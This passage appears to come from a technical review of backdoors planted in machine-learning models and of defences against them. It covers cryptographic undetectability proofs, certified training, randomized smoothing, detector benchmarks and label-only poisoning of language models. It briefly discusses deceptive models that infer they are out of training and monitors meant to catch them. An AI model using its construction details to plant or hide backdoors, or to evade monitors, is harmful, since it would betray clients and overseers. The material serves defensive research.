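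They also point out a flaw in the analogy. In the game, the attacker needs a method that works for a randomly drawn target, whereas deceptive behaviour would arise from the model's architecture and training data without any such restriction. A defence that retrains the model on its own answers might succeed only because of that restriction, and a similar learning process is supposed to have produced the deception. They consider mechanistic defences more promising, since a monitor might recognise the part of the model that infers it is no longer in training, but they have few examples of such defences.

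Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits used in the proof, though a trained network may well be hard to understand in a looser sense. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they have access to the whole training process. More access would also help the defender in the proof, who could easily check the label of x* with the full key.

### Correcting answers without recognising bad inputs

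In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) asked whether mitigation can succeed where detection is impossible. In their setting, the defender trains the model honestly and the attacker only supplies inputs, so the results do not cover an attacker like Snoogle, who plants a backdoor in the model.

Gluch and Goldwasser proved that mitigation and detection are equivalent for classification. Mitigation implies detection because each input has only one correct label, so a defender who can compute a reliable label can compare it with the model's answer and treat any disagreement as a sign of attack. This comparison fails for generative tasks, where many outputs may be correct. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation works but detection is provably impossible, assuming several advanced cryptographic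 tools. The mitigation step needs far fewer samples than the original training.

An October 2026 revision, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), recasts this as a comparison between computation done before the input arrives and computation done after. Each input in their task records the state of a long computation that parallel computing cannot speed up, and the input's level is the number of steps completed. A correct answer to an input of level ℓ is another valid input whose level is at least ℓ + √ℓ.

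An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it as new questions. If training took S steps, about 2√S rounds would reach level S, where the model can no longer rely on work done in training. At some point the model answers incorrectly, and the attacker submits the question it got wrong. Encryption hides the level, so the defender cannot recognise this question as unusual. But a defender who computes after receiving it can carry out the missing √S steps directly on the encrypted state. For S = 1,000,000, the attacker needs about 2,000 rounds and the defender about 1,000 extra steps.

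On this task, a defence that computes after seeing the input is therefore stronger than any fixed model that takes little enough computation to evaluate. But the task is artificial. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Francesco Croce and colleagues, who tested defences of this type for image classifiers and found that none improved on fixed models, though all needed more computation for each prediction.

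### Proof that training ran as agreed

A client might also prevent a planter from installing a backdoor. Cryptographers have developed proofs of correct computation, which let a weak computer quickly check that a powerful one ran a given program on given data. Goldwasser and colleagues consider using these proofs in the 2022 paper. Snoogle would deliver the model with a proof that running the agreed training program on the agreed data produced exactly these weights. This would rule out the signature backdoor, because the agreed program would never add a signature check.

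It would not exclude the random-feature backdoor, whose planter runs the agreed program but tampers with its random numbers. These need a guarantee of their own, and the 2022 paper lists three ways to get one:

- The client supplies the random numbers as part of the program's input.
- The trainer proves to the client that it sampled the numbers correctly.
- A group of servers, at least one of them honest, generates the numbers together by a coin-flipping protocol.

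In a simple protocol of the last type, each server first commits to a secret random string, much as if it had sealed the string in an envelope. All the servers then reveal their strings and add them together. If one string is truly random and the others were fixed independently of it, the sum is truly random too. The commitments prevent a dishonest server from choosing its string after seeing the rest. (A practical protocol must also deal with servers that refuse to open their envelopes.)

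Certified random numbers would also help against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. Honestly generated first layers have the same weakness as backdoored ones, but Snoogle would have to search for it like anyone else.

Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, though Goldwasser and colleagues hope that the technology will improve. They consider it a more serious limitation that the bank and Snoogle must agree on the training program. The approach works if the bank knows how to train the model and only rents Snoogle's computers. If the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle also designs the program, and a proof that the program ran correctly does not show that Snoogle designed it honestly. The 2022 paper leaves that case to future work.

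## Experiments on trained networks

Smoothing is useful only if the network stays accurate under the noise. Cohen and colleagues measured this in 2019 on 500 ImageNet photographs, with networks they had trained on noisy pictures. For each radius, the table gives the noise level that worked best, the share of photographs the smoothed network classified correctly, and the share it also certified at that radius.

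| Certified radius | σ | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. A change of length 1 could move each of 1,000 colour values by 8 of their 255 steps. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy by 23 points. With σ = 0.25, the procedure gave no answer 12% of the time when it used 100 noisy copies per photograph, and 1% of the time when it used 10,000.

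Photographs tolerate this much noise because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels shrinks a picture from 224 by 224 to 56 by 56 and cuts the noise to a quarter of its strength, but keeps much of the content. Larger pictures can therefore tolerate a higher σ, as Cohen and colleagues point out, and the certified radius grows with σ.

At radius 1, the 2019 result is still well above that of the Lipschitz-based networks described earlier, although those networks' certificates take less computation to produce and hold with certainty.

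### Later gains in accuracy and speed

Some of the best results since 2019 come from putting a denoiser in front of the classifier. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, as the denoiser and left the classifier unchanged. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found that the denoiser misjudges the noise, so its output differs from a real picture. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the difference grew with σ. They trained the classifier to cope with the denoiser's worst mistakes and reported the highest certified accuracies yet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A bank that can only query Snoogle's model could use the 2022 method but not this improvement, which requires retraining the classifier.

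*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports much higher numbers on CIFAR-10, 84% to 86% at radius 0.5 and 76% to 81% at radius 3. These radii limit the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, so they are not comparable with Euclidean ones. For a picture with 3,072 colour values, a radius of 0.5 in this measure guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.009. The method also replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. A planter's network may be far from linear there, so a client can't trust the resulting radius as they could one obtained by sampling.

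The other obstacle is computing time. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the 2019 method takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It instead uses a second network to predict the vote shares directly, with a one-time calibration on known examples. Guarantees from this kind of calibration normally require new inputs to resemble those examples. An application that Snoogle has edited may not resemble them, so the bank would still have to take the noisy samples itself.

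### Planted backdoors in nine combinations of network and data

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 planted backdoors in trained image classifiers, modelling them on the 2022 constructions. None of them tested smoothing, so the evidence on smoothing comes from separate experiments.

The most detailed results come from *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026). Their planter starts from an honestly trained network and changes only the fully connected layers at its end, adding a hidden pattern and random noise that masks it. The same trigger is then meant to move any picture into a class of the planter's choice. They tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) and a vision transformer (ViT) on pictures from CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). The table gives averages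 over ten runs, in per cent. The last column shows the trigger's success rate after the defender trained the final layers further on 390 to 730 clean pictures.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
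| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | Small | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | Small | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The backdoor worked on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images but was less reliable on other datasets. On traffic signs, its success rate had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points across runs. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, compared with the 1.5 to 8 points reported in the paper's abstract.

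Further training removed the backdoor almost completely in two of the nine combinations and barely affected it in three. It restored ordinary accuracy much faster than it removed the backdoor. After one pass through the clean pictures, the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. A bank therefore could not use accuracy to judge whether the backdoor was gone.

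The trigger may change each colour value by just under a tenth of the full range, so the trigger's length can reach 5.2 on a CIFAR-10 picture. By the overlap argument, the bank would need σ = 3.9 to guarantee that such a trigger moves a smoothed score by at most 1, and this is almost four times the highest noise level in the ImageNet table. Weaker noise might still disable the trigger, but this would have to be tested. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that research should turn to defences that work without detection, though the only one of these they tested was further training.

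### Three detectors and a simpler test

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. For each combination, every detector examined ten backdoored networks and ten clean ones. Its advantage was the absolute difference between the share of backdoored networks it flagged and the share of clean ones. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and 0.12 across all three. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every network or none. UNICORN reached 0.5 in two combinations but did little better than guessing in most others.

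These averages are about what chance would produce. With ten networks in each group, a detector that flipped a coin would have an average advantage of about 0.18, because a chance difference in either direction counts. The groups are therefore too small to reveal a modest real advantage.

Measuring accuracy would have worked much better in some cases. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the clean ResNet-18 networks had an average accuracy of 86.8% (standard deviation 0.6 points), while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). If both sets of accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a client who rejects every network below 85% has an advantage of about 0.9. The client must know what accuracy to expect, and a bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise may not know this. The accuracy gap was much smaller for the vision transformers.

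### The noise-altered reference model

An advantage of 0.9 is consistent with the paper's theorem that no efficient test can find the backdoor, because the theorem describes what happens as the layers become ever wider and doesn't specify how wide they must be. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than the cryptographic definition, since the tester's advantage must shrink towards zero but need not become negligible.

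Like the 2022 ReLU variant, the theorem rests on the sparse PCA assumption. In that variant, the honest trainer draws weights from a known distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so Choudhary and colleagues supply one by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of the honestly trained network that the planter would change. The backdoored network contains the same kind of noise plus the hidden pattern. According to the theorem, no efficient tester can tell these two networks apart. The clean networks in the detector tests were copies of honestly trained networks with this kind of noise added.

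They justify the comparison by showing that the noise hardly changes what the network does. The noise-altered copies classified 97.2% to almost 100% of test pictures the same way as the originals, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.24 points. A detector that never flags a clean network must therefore accept the noise-altered copy. If it can't distinguish the copy from the backdoored network, it must accept the backdoored network too.

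An honest trainer has no obvious reason to add noise to finished weights, so a client such as the bank could reject any network that shows signs of it, whether or not it contains a backdoor. The theorem doesn't rule out a test for the noise itself. The training loss might reveal it, since honest training brings the last layer close to a minimum and added noise moves it away. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that the reference distribution of weights is no longer one that occurs naturally. Like the guarantee for obfuscated networks, this one therefore holds only if the client accepts altered models as normal.

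The experiments also differ from the proof in how the secret direction is chosen. The proof's sparse PCA assumption concerns a direction chosen at random, while the direction in the experiments depends partly on an optimisation that a defender could repeat. Choudhary and colleagues reply that different runs of the optimisation end in different directions, but this is a weaker property than being chosen at random.

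### Directions that the network already has

In six of the nine combinations that Choudhary and colleagues tested, the triggers worked on fewer than 3% of pictures when the network had no backdoor. Eggen and colleagues tested another design and found a much less clear difference between networks with and without a backdoor. Their planter strengthens a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, and the trigger pushes pictures of one class into the other.

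The experiments used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images, with 16 pairs of classes in all. The triggers succeeded in 85% to 100% of cases on backdoored networks and in 0% to 96% on networks without a backdoor. One trigger made a vision transformer classify cars as trucks 95% of the time after tampering and 91% of the time before, so the backdoor gave an attacker little advantage over searching for adversarial examples. Another trigger, on blood cells, succeeded 89% of the time after tampering and 0% before.

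Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the tampering is undetectable but don't prove it. Their secret direction is not random, and they assume that a strong tester could estimate it. They limit the conjecture to clients who cannot train clean models for comparison.

The experiments covered seven defences: removing little-used weights, further training, a combination of the two, capping large weights, adding noise to the weights, Neural Cleanse and a detector called SmoothInv. The defences that alter weights directly were allowed to lower accuracy by at most 5%. Removing, capping or adding noise to weights left the trigger's success rate above 70% in 42 of 48 tests.

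Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable, but two of their results suggest otherwise. On one tissue-image pair, capping the weights lowered the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% on the honest network. On a blood-cell pair, the rate fell from 90% to 54%, compared with 49%. In both cases, capping removed most of the increase due to the backdoor and reduced accuracy by one to three points.

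Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors. Of these tests, SmoothInv is the most similar to smoothing because it averages over noisy copies of a picture, but it does this to reconstruct the trigger, not to produce a safer answer. Its reconstructed triggers also worked for classes that the planter had not targeted, so they did not reliably identify the target class. Adding noise to the weights can't replace a smoothing test, because the smoothing theorem concerns noise on the inputs.

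### The signature backdoor on photographs

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* tested the signature construction by hiding the signature in the last binary digits of the colour values. A valid signature lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 92.3% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.1% to 1.0% on ImageNet. With an invalid signature, accuracy matched that of the honest network. The undetectability claim covers only clients who can send queries, and the paper tested no defence against the backdoor.

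A client might detect this version by its running time. Extracting and checking the signature took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary prediction, and the network has to look for a signature in every picture, triggered or not. The black-box definition considers only the model's answers, so the proof does not cover a client who also measures how long they take. The paper suggests that parallel processing could reduce the delay.

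Smoothing should easily defeat these triggers, although nobody measured this here. One misplaced pixel was enough to stop the backdoor from working. Noise with σ = 0.01 moves each colour value by about 2.5 of its 255 steps, so the last binary digit is nearly random after rounding. The chance that all 512 bits of the shorter signature survive in a given noisy copy is then about 10⁻¹⁵⁴.

The smoothing theorem also covers these triggers. The longer signatures came from Dilithium, the scheme behind the ML-DSA standard, and are 2,420 bytes long. Hiding one in the lowest bits of 19,360 colour values changes the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.55. With σ = 0.5, that change can move a smoothed score by at most 0.83, however the planter built the signature check.

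### Backdoors installed only through labels

In all three designs, the planter edits the finished network. Many attackers, however, can only corrupt the training data. Kaneko's theorem, introduced earlier, covers such attackers when their rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels. Installing such a rule amounts to learning it, so an attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples can recover an installed rule by running the same training. The defender can then test whether an input is a trigger by giving it to the newly trained model and checking for the planted behaviour.

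If the attack misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 3% of other inputs, the defender's copy is wrong on at most 5% of all inputs. The argument holds only if both kinds of error are limited, because a model that misbehaves on every input has a perfect attack success rate without having learned any rule.

Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input when the model runs, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, which is how obfuscation can defeat the defender.

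Kaneko tested both conclusions on four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum, reduced modulo 1,024, was at least 512. The attacker and defender trained the same base model on the same number of examples. Half of the test inputs were triggers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

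Under the easy rule, the attackers' models separated triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy when trained on 10,000 triggers, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. With only ten triggers, both were close to guessing. Under the hard rule, both stayed between 48% and 52%, however many examples they had. The attackers' models still memorised much of their training data, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on it, but this didn't carry over to new lists. The experiment shows only that ordinary training can't learn the hard rule. Another algorithm might, because lists of 16 numbers are far too short for cryptographic security.

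The results were similar for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or statistical word patterns as triggers. The attackers' average accuracies were 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defenders' were 84%, 80% and 88%.

The main practical limit is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which an attacker can make rare. Kaneko tested one way to obtain them, for backdoors triggered only by texts that contain every string in a fixed set of up to ten. When the defender received correct labels, attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 5% error. In a second version, the defender used Piccolo, an existing tool, to search the backdoored model for likely triggers and labelled them by the model's response. With one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples,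 and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also relied on knowing the planted response, which a real defender might not know.

A defender can use a reconstructed rule to screen inputs, but the theorem doesn't cover detecting a backdoor without such examples or removing one from the model. It also doesn't apply if the attacker has another way to put the rule into the model, as the 2022 planter does. For example, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights in 2024. Nor does the theorem cover an attacker who only supplies data but uses a secret key to optimise the poisoned inputs, because the key then affects the model through the inputs as well as the labels.
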